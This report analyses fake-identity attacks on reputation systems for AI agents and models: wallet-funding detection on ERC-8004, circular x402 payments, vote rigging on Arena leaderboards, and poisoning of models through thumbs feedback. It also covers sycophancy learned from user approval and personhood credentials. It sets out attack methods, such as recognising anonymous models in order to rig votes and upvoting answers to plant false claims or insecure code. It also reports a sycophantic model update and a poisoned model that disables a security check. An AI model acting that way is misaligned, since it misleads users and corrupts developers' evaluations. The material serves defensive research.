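The study flagged raters by tracing where their money came from. A new wallet usually can't pay a transaction fee until another wallet sends it some currency. The researchers identified the wallet that first funded each rater, then that wallet's first funder, and so on back to a starting point. Raters with the same starting point form a group, which can span several blockchains.

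A shared funder suggests a common origin but doesn't prove one. The paper's abstract describes the flagged raters as showing "coordinated Sybil behavior", while the description of the method and *AgentValve* both use the more careful term "candidate coordinated campaign".

The most obvious innocent explanation for a shared first funder is a cryptocurrency exchange. An exchange may pay out withdrawals to thousands of customers from the same few wallets, so strangers would have the same first funder. The researchers excluded funders that are programs on the blockchain, but the paper doesn't mention excluding exchanges or services that set up wallets for new users. Tracing funds back several steps adds to the problem, because if an exchange customer sends a friend their first funds, the friend's wallet ends up in the same group.

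According to *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a company that runs wallets for other people's agents normally funds them from one central account. This looks just like an attacker funding a set of fake raters. ERC-8004 has platforms of this general sort. For example, an account associated with a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 agent identities and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. If such a platform also paid its users' first fees, the funding test would group those users together, even if each decided independently what to rate.

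How much this matters depends on how many honest raters happen to share a funder. Call that share *f*, and suppose the test catches every Sybil identity. If the test flags a share *q* of all raters, the true share of Sybil identities is

(*q* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

If *f* were 5%, the true shares would be about 72% on Ethereum, 57% on BNB Smart Chain and 90% on Base, close to the published figures. If *f* were 50%, they would be 47%, 18% and 81%. The study gives no estimate of *f*. Repeating the count without known exchange wallets would be a simple way to narrow the range.

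The behaviour of the largest groups is stronger evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 raters with a common funder gave 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain. They gave 6,295 of them within 24 hours, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. On Ethereum, nine raters with a common funder gave 90 ratings to just three agents. Each rated all three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100. Nine unrelated exchange customers seem unlikely to behave that way.

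In the clearest case, on Base, one operator funded 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten scores of 100, to ten agents, and 79 of them never did anything again. Fifty-six had identical histories of eight transactions and ten ratings. The main count excludes these wallets because the operator funded them through a program on the blockchain. The funding test can therefore miss an obvious group as well as flag innocent people.

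It is less clear what the flagged raters wanted. If they were inflating scores, removing their ratings should lower an agent's score. On Ethereum it did, by a median of 7 to 11 points depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. On the other two blockchains, the median score rose. The flagged raters there had given lower scores than everyone else, but they rated nearly every kind of agent, so they don't appear to have been attacking a competitor. On Base, many tags concern risk, such as "contractrisk". Some of the flagged wallets may belong to automated services that scan every agent in the registry, and others may be collecting rewards for activity.

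Even an openly run scanning service could mislead a client, because five ratings from five of its wallets look like five opinions.

### What a receipt costs to fake

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends that every rating refer to a verifiable interaction, such as a completed payment. ERC-8004 has an optional field for this, but nothing checks it. On Base, 770 ratings declared a payment, and 92.6% of them came from flagged raters, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. The researchers conclude that the declarations are meaningless because a rater can write anything in the field.

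However, the same paper also found that 669 ratings on Base cited a payment that exists on the blockchain. Only 57 of the 770 ratings were not flagged, so at least 612 of the 669 came from flagged raters. Fake raters may have made real payments or copied the identifiers of other people's payments. The funding test may also have wrongly flagged customers of one marketplace, since 668 of the 669 payments went through the same escrow account, which holds a buyer's money until the agent has done the work.

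The researchers propose that the registry confirm that the payment went to the rated agent's own registered wallet. These 668 payments went to the marketplace's escrow account instead, and they don't show which agent each payment was for. The check would therefore reject nearly all the ratings that cite a real payment, unless the marketplace also published that information.

A larger weakness is that even a perfect check on payments can't stop an attacker from paying itself and losing only the transaction fee, as with the invented customers in the previous section. A provider that charges $10 per job can send the same $10 through one new wallet after another, and each purchase produces a valid receipt for a top rating.

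With x402, the attacker may not pay the fee, because an intermediary called a facilitator usually covers it. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base over 280 days. In 21% of them, a wallet had paid itself or the money had circulated within a closed group of wallets. Another 64% moved between wallets linked by a common funder or by suspiciously similar addresses, which could mean fake trade or a platform's internal bookkeeping. Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $355,583 in transaction fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators would pay those fees. Ling and colleagues didn't connect these payments to ratings, but the same technique would produce as many receipts as an attacker wanted.

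Giving larger purchases more weight doesn't solve this, because the same money can be spent repeatedly in a circle. In Ling and colleagues' data, the provably fake payments averaged about 82 cents and the rest about 19 cents. Weighting ratings by the amount paid would have given the fake payments more influence than counting each payment equally would have.

A commission makes the loop expensive. If the marketplace keeps 10% of each $10 job, each fake rating costs the provider $1. The provider in the earlier example needed 20 fake ratings to raise its average from 80 to 90, so it would now pay $20. A rival needed only three to lower the average from 80 to 70, but a rival can't pay itself. It has to buy three jobs from the agent it is attacking, for $30 in total, and the victim keeps that money minus the commission. With receipts, lowering this score therefore costs more than raising it, although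 it takes fewer fakes.

So receipts protect better against suppression than against inflation. But the rival may recover some of its $30 by using what it bought or asking for a refund. A platform could cancel ratings for refunded purchases, but then a provider could remove any bad review by refunding the customer, which might cost less than any other way of managing its reputation.

A platform can also look for the loop directly. Ling and colleagues ask whether money ends up with someone outside the payer's control, since a seller has no normal reason to send its income back to the account that funded its customers. An attacker can hide the returning money by passing it through an exchange. Anduin, discussed in the previous section, does not need to find loops because it counts only what customers have paid to providers the buyer already knows.

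### Honest raters without a receipt

Some people with useful information have no receipt, perhaps because they used an agent for free or saw a colleague use it. Requiring a receipt suits ratings of paid work, but it would exclude complaints from people harmed by an agent they never paid, as would a rule based on trust links.

A record of the task could replace the payment receipt, but someone has to confirm that it is accurate. If the rated agent signs the record, it can sign for invented clients and refuse to sign for unhappy ones, as it could under the early draft of ERC-8004. An escrow service or marketplace that sees both sides of the job would be a more reliable signer, though it may earn more if its agents look good.

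Receipts also reveal who buys what. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out that anyone can list all the feedback a client has given to an ERC-8004 agent and use it to infer the client's trading patterns or methods of analysis. An investment fund would probably rather leave no ratings than show competitors which data services its agents use. ACTA also notes that filtering raters as the standard intends requires identifying them. A later section describes credentials that could reduce this conflict between filtering and privacy.

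### Timing, devices and text

Where raters can't supply receipts, or receipts are too easy to fake, a platform has to look for other signs that accounts have a common origin, such as how they are funded, when they act, what devices they use, and how they write.

Timing has already exposed Sybil identities among AI agents, such as the four Moltbook accounts that acted within a second of each other. But methods from older markets are often based on the assumption that honest users are people and that anything mechanical is suspicious. Ling and colleagues reviewed the signs that investigators use to detect fake trading, such as identical amounts, regular intervals and common funding, and concluded that most are unreliable for AI agents. An honest agent may buy the same one-cent data feed every ten minutes, day and night, from a wallet that its company tops up automatically.

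Ling and colleagues think perfect regularity still has some value as evidence, because real demand usually varies. But an agent that runs on a schedule may be just as regular, and an attacker can easily add random delays to its program.

If forty accounts on a travel site all log in from one phone, they probably belong to one person. A shared network address is much weaker evidence that AI agents have the same owner, because most agents run on rented servers and many unrelated customers use the same few cloud companies. A blockchain registry records only the transaction, so it has no device information to check.

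Similar text used to be one of the best clues to a common origin, because inventing hundreds of different reviews took a person a long time. A platform can search for exact copies, or use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and then look for texts with similar numbers. Bulk operators on ERC-8004 have often reused the same text. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* applied the second method to agents' descriptions of themselves. The 98,702 usable descriptions contained only 14,530 different texts, and 49,187 agents shared a single one. Merging nearly identical texts removed only another 547.

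Some ratings show slightly more effort. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) displays a rating of 100 for an agent on Base, with a comment that Capminal's reputation system "supports more secure autonomous decision-making". A second Quicknode page, also titled *Feedback #1* (2026), displays another 100 given to the same agent ten minutes later, with a comment that the system "backs safer autonomous decision-making". Each rating is number 1 from its wallet, so the two probably came from different wallets.

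A comparison of meanings would easily find the pair, but a search for exact copies would miss it. Both texts also have a wrongly capitalized "The" after the opening phrase ("Basically," in one and "In my opinion," in the other), as if a program had added the phrase to a finished sentence. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that one program wrote both. Two people could have used the same review-writing tool.

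A good language model wouldn't leave that capital letter. Asked for 500 reviews from 500 customers, it can give each a different job, complaint and way of writing, so neither method of matching would find much. The remaining clue may be a general AI style. RNWY, a vendor in this market, reports ERC-8004 reviews that open with filler, use words like "robust" and "scalable", and sound plausible but describe no actual interaction. RNWY found a more reliable clue in the wallets, which were brand new.

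Style analysis could help on a hotel site, where most honest guests presumably write their own reviews, though it would also flag a guest who asked a chatbot to tidy up the grammar. It helps much less when the raters are AI agents, because all of their reviews are AI-written, honest or not. To find a common origin, a platform needs to know who asked for the reviews. Style would show only which model wrote them, and unrelated companies' agents may run on the same model.

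An attacker can vary almost everything about an attack except its goal. To inflate an agent's rating, for example, the attacker has to give that agent high scores. For the nine raters on Ethereum, the researchers measured the variety of ratings as the number of equally common values that would produce the same variety. This number was 17.9 for tags but only 1.7 for scores, because nearly all the scores were 100. It therefore makes sense to focus more on which agents a group rates, and in which direction, than on wording.

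Attackers can also disguise their targets by rating many other agents honestly or at random. At a quarter of a cent per rating on Base, a thousand extra ratings would cost less than $3. The groups found so far did not try hard to hide, perhaps because they had no reason to. Better-disguised groups would be missing from the published counts, so those counts could be too low as well as too high.

### Why most flagged raters may be honest

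Suppose a platform has 10,000 honest raters and 500 Sybil identities. Its detector catches 90% of the Sybil identities and wrongly flags 5% of the honest raters, so it flags 450 Sybil identities and 500 honest raters. About 53% of the flagged raters are honest, even though the detector is right far more often than it is wrong, because honest raters outnumber Sybil identities by 20 to 1. To reduce the honest share of flagged raters to 10%, the platform would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%.

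The harm this does depends on what the platform does with the flagged raters. If it leaves them out of an average score, Sybil identities fall from 4.8% of the raters counted to 0.5%. The platform also loses 5% of its honest ratings, but this hardly matters if the detector flags honest raters roughly at random. If the platform bans the flagged accounts or discards their complaints, it punishes 500 honest people along with the 450 fake accounts it catches.

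False alarms often come in clusters. A detector that looks for similar text and close timing could flag all of the thousand users who used the same template to report their deleted files. Someone who saw only an average false-alarm rate of 5% would not know that the detector's mistakes are concentrated in serious incidents.

If two detectors each perform as above and make independent errors, both will flag 405 of the Sybil identities but only 25 honest raters, so requiring both warning signs reduces the honest share of flagged raters to 6%. The detectors may instead make the same mistakes. Customers of one wallet company share a funder, and their agents may also run on the same servers and at the same times, so both detectors could flag the same honest customers. If both flag the same 500 honest raters along with the 405 Sybil identities, 55% of the raters flagged by both are honest, and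 the gain disappears.

The results change if Sybil identities are in the majority, as they may be on ERC-8004. With 9,000 Sybil identities and 1,000 honest raters, the original detector would flag 8,100 Sybil identities and only 50 honest raters. The strength of a flag as evidence therefore varies between platforms, and a platform can't judge it without some idea of how common Sybil identities are, which is usually what it wanted the detector to find out.

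Investigating a random sample by other means breaks this circle, as it does with correlated complaints. Tuenti's moderators did this when they tested SybilRank, so that network had a measured error rate. Nobody can easily do the same for anonymous wallets. Ling and colleagues had no confirmed genuine payments to compare with, so they concluded only that between $187,861 and $20.3 million of the $44.1 million in payments was genuinely independent trade. The lower figure is what demonstrably reached a service they could name, and the upper one is everything they couldn't prove was fake. A hundredfold range is not much use for setting a price, but it represents the uncertainty more honestly than a single number, and published counts of Sybil raters would be better given as ranges too.

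### Limiting influence instead of banning raters

Besides checking receipts, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends several changes to ERC-8004:

- separating working agents from names that someone has merely reserved;
- giving each tag a fixed unit and range, with one standard tag for an overall rating;
- replacing the average with a median or trimmed mean, and limiting how much each rater can contribute;
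- capping the combined influence of raters who share a funder;
- making influence more expensive as the value at stake rises, for example through a deposit that a rater loses after a successful dispute.

If the registry can't demand evidence at first, the researchers suggest that it at least show how many of an agent's ratings come with evidence and how many don't. This seems like the best place to start because it excludes nobody, and a client hiring an agent for a large job could still choose to ignore ratings without evidence.

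Fixed ranges would stop the rating of −155,000, and a limit per rater would stop the wallet on Base that rated a single agent 1,181 times. Neither would do much against someone who spreads ratings across many wallets. The researchers also want reputation to stay separate on each blockchain until the ratings are more reliable. Their data support this caution, since scores for the 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base were almost uncorrelated between the two blockchains (0.05).

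The cap on shared funders deals with groups like the 80 wallets on Base, provided it also covers wallets funded through a program. It is gentler than deletion because a group of honest people keeps some influence. But if every group counted as a single rater, all the customers of a large exchange would share one vote. A platform could set the cap between one vote per group and one vote per wallet by treating the group's errors as partly correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the formula given earlier for the effective number of raters would count the 80 wallets as nine raters.

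Attackers can also plan around a public cap by withdrawing money from several exchanges or buying wallets that other people have already funded. Each fake rater then costs more than a fraction of a cent, so the cap helps somewhat, but the evidence so far doesn't show how much more.

A deposit would raise the price further. ERC-8004's third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, could supply some of the evidence to decide disputes. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left out this registry because it held too little data to analyse, and the study of all three blockchains found no working deployment on any of their main networks.

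## User votes and thumbs ratings of AI models

Most people who judge an AI system do so with a click, either choosing the better of two answers on a ranking site or pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's reply. Millions of these judgments are made without proof of purchase. Ranking sites use the votes to compare models and agents, while developers use the thumbs ratings to test and train them. An attacker can target either use, and some attacks need only one account.

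### How votes on pairs become a ranking

The best-known ranking site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A user types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer anonymously, and the user votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear affect the ranking, and users may vote as often as they like.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for comparing items in pairs. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, the method assumes that

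P(a user prefers A to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring model a chance of about 73%. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes at once.

Each model's score depends on all the votes, so a vote between two models can change the rank of a third. Suppose models A and B have never been compared with each other, but each has been compared with C 100 times. A won 60 of its comparisons and B won 64, so B ranks higher. An attacker then adds seven votes for C over B. B's record against C becomes 64 wins and 43 losses, slightly worse than A's 60 and 40, so A overtakes B even though none of the seven votes involved A.

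*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) connects this weakness to the Borda count, an older voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks below it. Voters can help their favourite by ranking its closest rival lower than they think it deserves. Political scientists have documented this tactic in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count in some elections. Rankings based on Bradley-Terry scores have the same problem. They also depend on the number of votes on each side, so they can't be false-name-proof in the strict sense discussed earlier.

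### How many votes an attacker needs

To promote a model, an attacker must first recognise its anonymous answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that simple software could do this with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models tested. A model's own developer could probably do even better. The study then simulated attacks on a copy of the ranking built from 1.7 million real votes.

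Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 rigged votes, and raising another from 129th to 125th took 381. Because the site picks models at random, the attacker had to start about 206,000 conversations for the first attack and about 24,000 for the second to get the target model often enough.

Such an attack needs Sybil identities only if the site limits how much each account can do. Without a limit, one account is enough, and the main expense is building the recognition software, which cost about $440. If the site blocked each account after 100 conversations, moving a model from fifth to first place would take 2,060 accounts. They would cost $206 at ten cents each, which would hardly deter an attacker, or $10,300 if each account needed its own phone number and cost $5.

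Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to the site's developers in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and a way to detect malicious users, and the developers were adding logins and CAPTCHAs when the paper appeared in January 2025. They knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

The paper also proposes ignoring or discounting votes on previously used prompts. Preparing the recognition software for each new prompt would cost an attacker about $2.20, or at least $6,900 for 3,127 votes. This defence may be weaker than those figures suggest, because Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, built software that also worked on prompts it had not seen in training. An attacker with such software could have a language model write as many new prompts as needed.

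A site can also look for accounts that vote unlike everyone else. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this caught an attacker who voted at random when the target model was absent, but missed one who voted according to the public ranking instead. To detect the second kind of attacker, the site can publish a slightly altered ranking, so that accounts that follow it stand out. Larger alterations make these accounts easier to detect but make the ranking less useful to honest readers.

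Min and colleagues made the attack more efficient by voting on every pair. The site has over 190 models, so a given model appears in only about 1% of contests, and an attacker who waits for it wastes most of their effort. In their simulation, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared. The target rose five or six places even when it never appeared. A few hundred votes could produce a smaller gain.

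These figures assume that the attacker always knows which models are answering. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where software had to recognise them, the average gain was three to five places.

Min and colleagues also tested a filter that discards surprising results, which could be applied even if the attacker spread its votes across many accounts. The strictest version dropped a vote whenever past results gave the losing model more than a 70% chance of winning, but the attacker still gained six or seven places. Such a filter also discards honest votes. If one model really beats another 75% of the time, the filter throws out the quarter of honest votes that favor the weaker model, which then appears never to win.

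### Changing the ranking without false votes

A November 2026 study by Fleisig and colleagues used more than 100,000 real votes on 55 models to test how far rigged votes could raise a model's ranking. With rigged votes capped at about 10% of the total, models rose by up to 20 places, and 23 could rise more than ten. Rigging less than 2% of the total was often enough to gain two or three places. Models ranked just below a group with similar scores were the easiest to move.

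The study also tested two ways to raise a target model's rank even if every vote is honest. The first is to choose prompts that suit the target. One model rose from 33rd place to 18th after the researchers added contests in Hungarian, and as few as 500 extra prompts could change a model's rank. The second is to enter copies of another model that the target beats more reliably than its rivals do. This usually raised the target by one to seven places, and by 15 in the best case.

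| Method | Largest gain | Identities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rigged votes | 20 places | One voter account, or many if the site limits each account |
| Honest votes on favourable prompts | 15 places | One voter account, or many if the site limits each account |
| Up to ten copies of another model | 15 places | Several model entries, no voter accounts |
| Copies and favourable prompts together | 45 places | Several model entries and at least one voter account |

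The 45-place gain is an extreme case, since only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places under the combined method. If one party enters the same model under ten names, checking voters' identities would not help, because the Sybil identities belong to the rated models rather than the raters. A developer could get much the same effect by openly releasing ten similar versions under its own name.

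Favourable prompts are harder to police, because genuine Hungarian speakers also vote on Hungarian prompts. Limiting each person to one account would reduce how much an attacker could skew the mix of prompts, but it wouldn't show which voters were trying to skew it. Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving each group of prompts equal weight, but an attacker could then look for a less obvious grouping. When the researchers grouped prompts by features such as creativity or mathematics instead of language, the largest gain was still 14 places.

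One defence against copies gives less weight to models that lose most of their contests. When tested, it cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

The number of manipulated votes needed to change a ranking grows roughly in proportion to its total votes. Arena's main text ranking has over five million votes, so 2% would be more than 100,000. Agent rankings can have far fewer votes. *Computer Agent Arena*, which compares agents that operate a computer, reported 2,201 votes on 12 agents, so 2% would be 44. The agents may be further apart than the 55 chatbots were, so 44 votes might not change the order, but casting them wouldn't cost much. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues didn't test any of their methods on a live site.

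### What protects the live rankings now

*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy in force since April, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is ranked. If Arena tested the model before release, its score stays provisional until it receives enough new votes. The model must also be publicly available, which makes it harder to flood the ranking with copies, although a slightly altered open model seems to qualify.

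Neither this policy nor the *FAQ* mentions logins, limits on votes per person or the removal of suspicious votes. The defences from 2025 may well still be in place, and a site has good reason not to publish the details, but outsiders can't tell how many fake votes it would take to change the ranking today.

Arena corrects for biases it can measure. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has since May counted votes from some ordinary chats that it turns into contests. Users in those contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies, so Arena adjusted the scores for both biases. It could do this because it knew which votes the biases might affect, but it doesn't know which votes come from an attacker.

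In July, Arena (2026) also introduced automatic scores to use while human votes accumulate. These scores could help check the votes too, since a model whose rating from votes was much higher than its automatic score would deserve a closer look.

Arena's ranking of agents, launched in June 2026, doesn't use votes on pairs. Arena randomly assigns a model to each session and compares how the sessions turn out. It began with five signals:

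- whether the user clicked approve or disapprove;
- whether the user's messages contained more praise or complaint;
- whether the agent fixed mistakes the user pointed out;
- how quickly it recovered from failed commands;
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist.

Arena has since revised several of these. A fake user can falsify the first three directly. The last two come from the agent's own activity, so a fake user can influence them only by choosing the task.

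Random assignment also makes faking approvals more work. Suppose 40 models share the sessions equally, and one of them has 4,000 verdicts, 70% of them approvals. Raising its rate to 75% takes 800 fake approvals, by the formula given earlier. An attacker would have to start about 32,000 tasks to be given that model 800 times, and each task takes longer than a chat prompt. However, an attacker who could recognise the other models could use their sessions to disapprove of them. An AI agent could also set the tasks and pose as the user. The method Arena published at the launch includes no check for fake users. It also gives recent sessions more weight, so an attacker has less old data to outweigh.

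### How a thumbs-up trains a model

Votes cast for a ranking can also be used to train models. Arena (2026) described using five million of its votes, along with explicit scoring criteria, to train the image generator FLUX.2-dev. The model then reached second place on Arena's own ranking. Rigged votes could therefore affect both the ranking and how models trained on those votes behave.

Chatbot developers often start by training a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge an answer. A reward model trained on choices between two answers usually learns through the Bradley-Terry formula, where *a* and *b* are now the scores of the two answers instead of two chatbots. One trained on thumbs ratings learns to predict the chance that a user will press thumbs-up.

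The developer can then use the predictions in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In rejection sampling, the chatbot writes several answers to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the best-scoring one as a training example. Other methods, such as KTO and DPO, skip the reward model. KTO learns directly from thumbs ratings, and DPO learns directly from pairs.

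All these methods work because a model generalises from the answers people rated to answers nobody has rated. An attacker can exploit this too.

### Poisoning through ordinary feedback

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, tested whether a user with no special access could plant a false claim in a model. Such a user can't write the chatbot's answers, but can prompt it in a way that sometimes produces the claim and upvote the answers that contain it. The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and 2,000 feedback examples, 10% of them poisoned. One false claim was about an invented African animal called a wag.

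Before the attack, the model picked the false statement about invented things in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts. In a comparison test, the researchers let the attacker put its own questions and answers straight into the training data, and the figure was 97%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would probably miss the attack.

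Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it would be in normal use. The model went back to its original answer when asked an open question, such as what a wag is, even with up to 2,000 poisoned examples. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time.

Code was an exception. With the original 200 poisoned examples, the model switched off a security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than overwriting facts it has learned. If so, poisoned examples are more likely to reinforce a bad habit that users don't notice than to teach the model about an invented animal.

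The results also depend on the training method. The main ones come from KTO. With DPO, the paper reports a multiple-choice figure of only 11%, which looks much weaker, although the paper calls it comparable.

These results don't show that the attack would work on a commercial chatbot. The models were small, and the researchers simulated the feedback log instead of collecting it through a live service. Hillel and colleagues also couldn't evaluate safeguards that a company might use, such as filtering the feedback, mixing it with judgments from paid annotators and testing the model before release. They did test one step of the attack on a stronger model, GPT-5, which produced the false statement in 43% of trials, so an attacker would have had responses to reward.

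The attack doesn't require Sybil identities, because one patient user could submit all 200 ratings. If the developer limited each account to ten ratings in the training data, the attacker would need 20 accounts, which is still very few.

### What honest thumbs get wrong

OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update is the clearest real case of thumbs data contributing to harm, and it involved no attacker. Besides the weakened reward signal described earlier, OpenAI pointed out that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The small group of users who tried the update before release also liked it, so the test didn't reveal the problem, and tests based on user approval can't reliably catch faults that users like.

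Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found that models trained to predict thumbs were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often ignore a useful clarifying question and reward the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
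- Users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor can score the activity instead of the answer.
- The predictor pays too much attention to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

Meta therefore based its main reward on trained annotators' judgments and used predicted thumbs only as an extra score in rejection sampling. This probably also makes poisoning harder, since a false claim boosted by fake thumbs-up ratings would still have to score well with a model trained on those judgments. Nie and colleagues didn't test that, and none of their four reasons concerns attackers.

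In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for conversations with the chatbot Claude that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgments and personal decisions. In the feedback data, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got thumbs-up more often than the baseline. People who leave feedback may not be typical users, and some may want to defer to the chatbot. But a developer who trained on those thumbs alone could encourage such conversations.

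### When honest feedback drowns out an attacker

The usual reply to worries about poisoning is that a large chatbot gets so much honest feedback that a few hundred fake ratings have little effect. This is a good argument when the attack targets something that many users rate and can judge for themselves, such as whether answers are too long. If there are ten million relevant honest ratings, an attacker needs about 1.1 million fake ones to supply 10% of the total. With a limit of ten ratings per account, that takes about 111,000 accounts, which a developer would have a fair chance of noticing. But the accounts might cost only about $11,000, at ten cents each, so the protection depends on the price of an account and how well the developer detects fake ones, as well as on the volume of honest feedback.

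A large volume of ratings gives much less protection when the attack has a narrow target. Suppose only 50 of ten million ratings concern answers about a small company. An attacker who adds 200 ratings of such answers supplies 0.002% of all ratings but 80% of those about the company.

Hillel and colleagues planted fake financial news in a model by mixing 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model chose the false statement 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the poisoned examples. They think the ordinary feedback did little to cancel the attack because it was about other things. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if honest users gave the same false claim a thumbs-down. Those votes might well help with a false stock market report, which users can look up. They would help less with insecure code, because the program runs and most users would have no reason to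 complain.

Honest votes weaken an attack on a ranking only slowly. When Min and colleagues added 100,000 honest votes alongside 20,000 rigged ones, the effect of the better attacks shrank by at most one place in the ranking. Honest votes mostly confirm the existing order, so they do little to counter rigged votes that all push in the same direction. If two models are nearly tied, even a small push can reverse their order.

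More honest feedback doesn't help at all against a bias that honest users share, such as a liking for flattery.

A developer can make dilution more effective by examining feedback by topic, limiting each account's contribution to a topic, and having annotators check topics where ratings suddenly change. Meta's process already removes prompts that are close in meaning to others before training, which would weaken an attack that repeated the same request. An attacker could use a language model to vary the requests, but they would still have to be about the claim the attacker wanted to plant.

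## Credentials that prove one person has one account

Limiting each account to ten ratings or 100 conversations does little good when another account costs ten cents. These limits would be much harder to evade if each person could hold only one account. Personhood credentials are a modern version of the names Friedman and Resnick proposed in 2001, which are free but can't be replaced.

### What the credential certifies

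Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, define a personhood credential as one certifying that its issuer believes the holder to be a real person who hasn't already received one from that issuer. A system of such credentials has to meet two requirements:

- The issuer gives each person at most one credential. It checks for earlier enrolment, and it makes credentials expire or repeats some check from time to time, so that a stolen or transferred credential doesn't stay useful.
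- The holder appears to each service under a pseudonym specific to that service. Nobody can link these pseudonyms to one another or trace them to the holder, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but a person can get credentials from several issuers. Adler and colleagues want several issuers because a single one would have too much power, and they want a limit because unlimited credentials would let one person pose as many. If a site accepts five issuers, one person can submit up to five ratings. The provider in the earlier example needed 20 fake ratings to raise its average from 80 to 90, so it would need at least four people who had enrolled with all five issuers. Most honest raters would probably enrol with only one, so each of those four people would count as much as five honest raters.

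Two of the paper's three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World, which issues credentials based on iris scans. The paper doesn't endorse any particular system.

A personhood credential is meant to limit each person to one account. A CAPTCHA, the kind of check that most sites use now, tests only whether somebody can do a task at that moment, so the same person can pass it a hundred times under different names. CAPTCHAs also no longer reliably exclude software. *Personhood Credentials* (Ide and Sharma, 2025) cites one study in which fewer than half of the people solved a CAPTCHA on the first try, and another in which bots were faster and more accurate than people.

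An identity check establishes who someone is, which is more than a rating site needs to know. It also leaves sensitive records behind. McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, reports a breach that allegedly began at the company IDScan.net.

A verified account has passed whatever check the platform chose, and that check may not limit how many accounts a person can have. For example, X requires a unique phone number from contributors to Community Notes, its system for adding and rating corrections to posts. According to Adler and colleagues, X says this helps stop people from creating many fake accounts to rate notes. But one person can get several phone numbers, so the rule only raises the price of each account.

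### One rating per person, with no name attached

Adler and colleagues leave the technical design open. In one common design, a person called Anna would enrol and rate an agent as follows:

1. Anna's phone generates a long random secret, *s*, and keeps it.
2. The issuer checks that Anna is a real person who hasn't enrolled before.
3. Her phone sends the issuer a commitment, which is a code computed from *s* that doesn't reveal it. The issuer adds the commitment to a public list.
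4. When Anna wants to rate an agent, her phone computes a service pseudonym, *N* = H(*s*, name of the service).
5. The phone sends the site *N*, the rating, and a proof that *N* comes from a secret with a commitment on the list.
6. The site checks the proof and looks for *N* among the ratings it already has. If it finds *N* there, it rejects the new rating or replaces the old one.

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a code of fixed length. The same input always gives the same code, so Anna can't get a second pseudonym for the same service. But nobody can work out *s* from the code, or tell that the codes for two services came from the same person.

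The site can decide how much "the name of the service" covers. If the name includes the agent's number, Anna has a different pseudonym for every agent. The site can then enforce one rating per person per agent without learning that the person who rated agent 417 also rated agent 418. If the name covers the whole site, all her ratings appear under one pseudonym. That would help the site spot and suspend someone who gives zero to every rival of one provider, but it would also create a record of which agents each person uses.

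The secret *s* has to be random. If it were a nine-digit tax number, a laptop could try all billion possibilities within minutes and find out whose pseudonym was whose. The issuer also must not know *s*, or it could compute every holder's pseudonym for every service.

Anna still has to prove that her commitment is on the list without showing which one it is. Her phone does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A simple version proves the statement "I know a square root of *y*". All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a very large number. If the site doesn't know that number's factors, it has no practical way to find a square root itself.

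Anna knows *x* and has published *y* = *x*². In each round, she picks a random number *r* and sends the site *r*². The site tosses a coin and asks her for either *r* or *rx*. It checks her answer by squaring it, which should give *r*² if it asked for *r* and *r*²*y* if it asked for *rx*.

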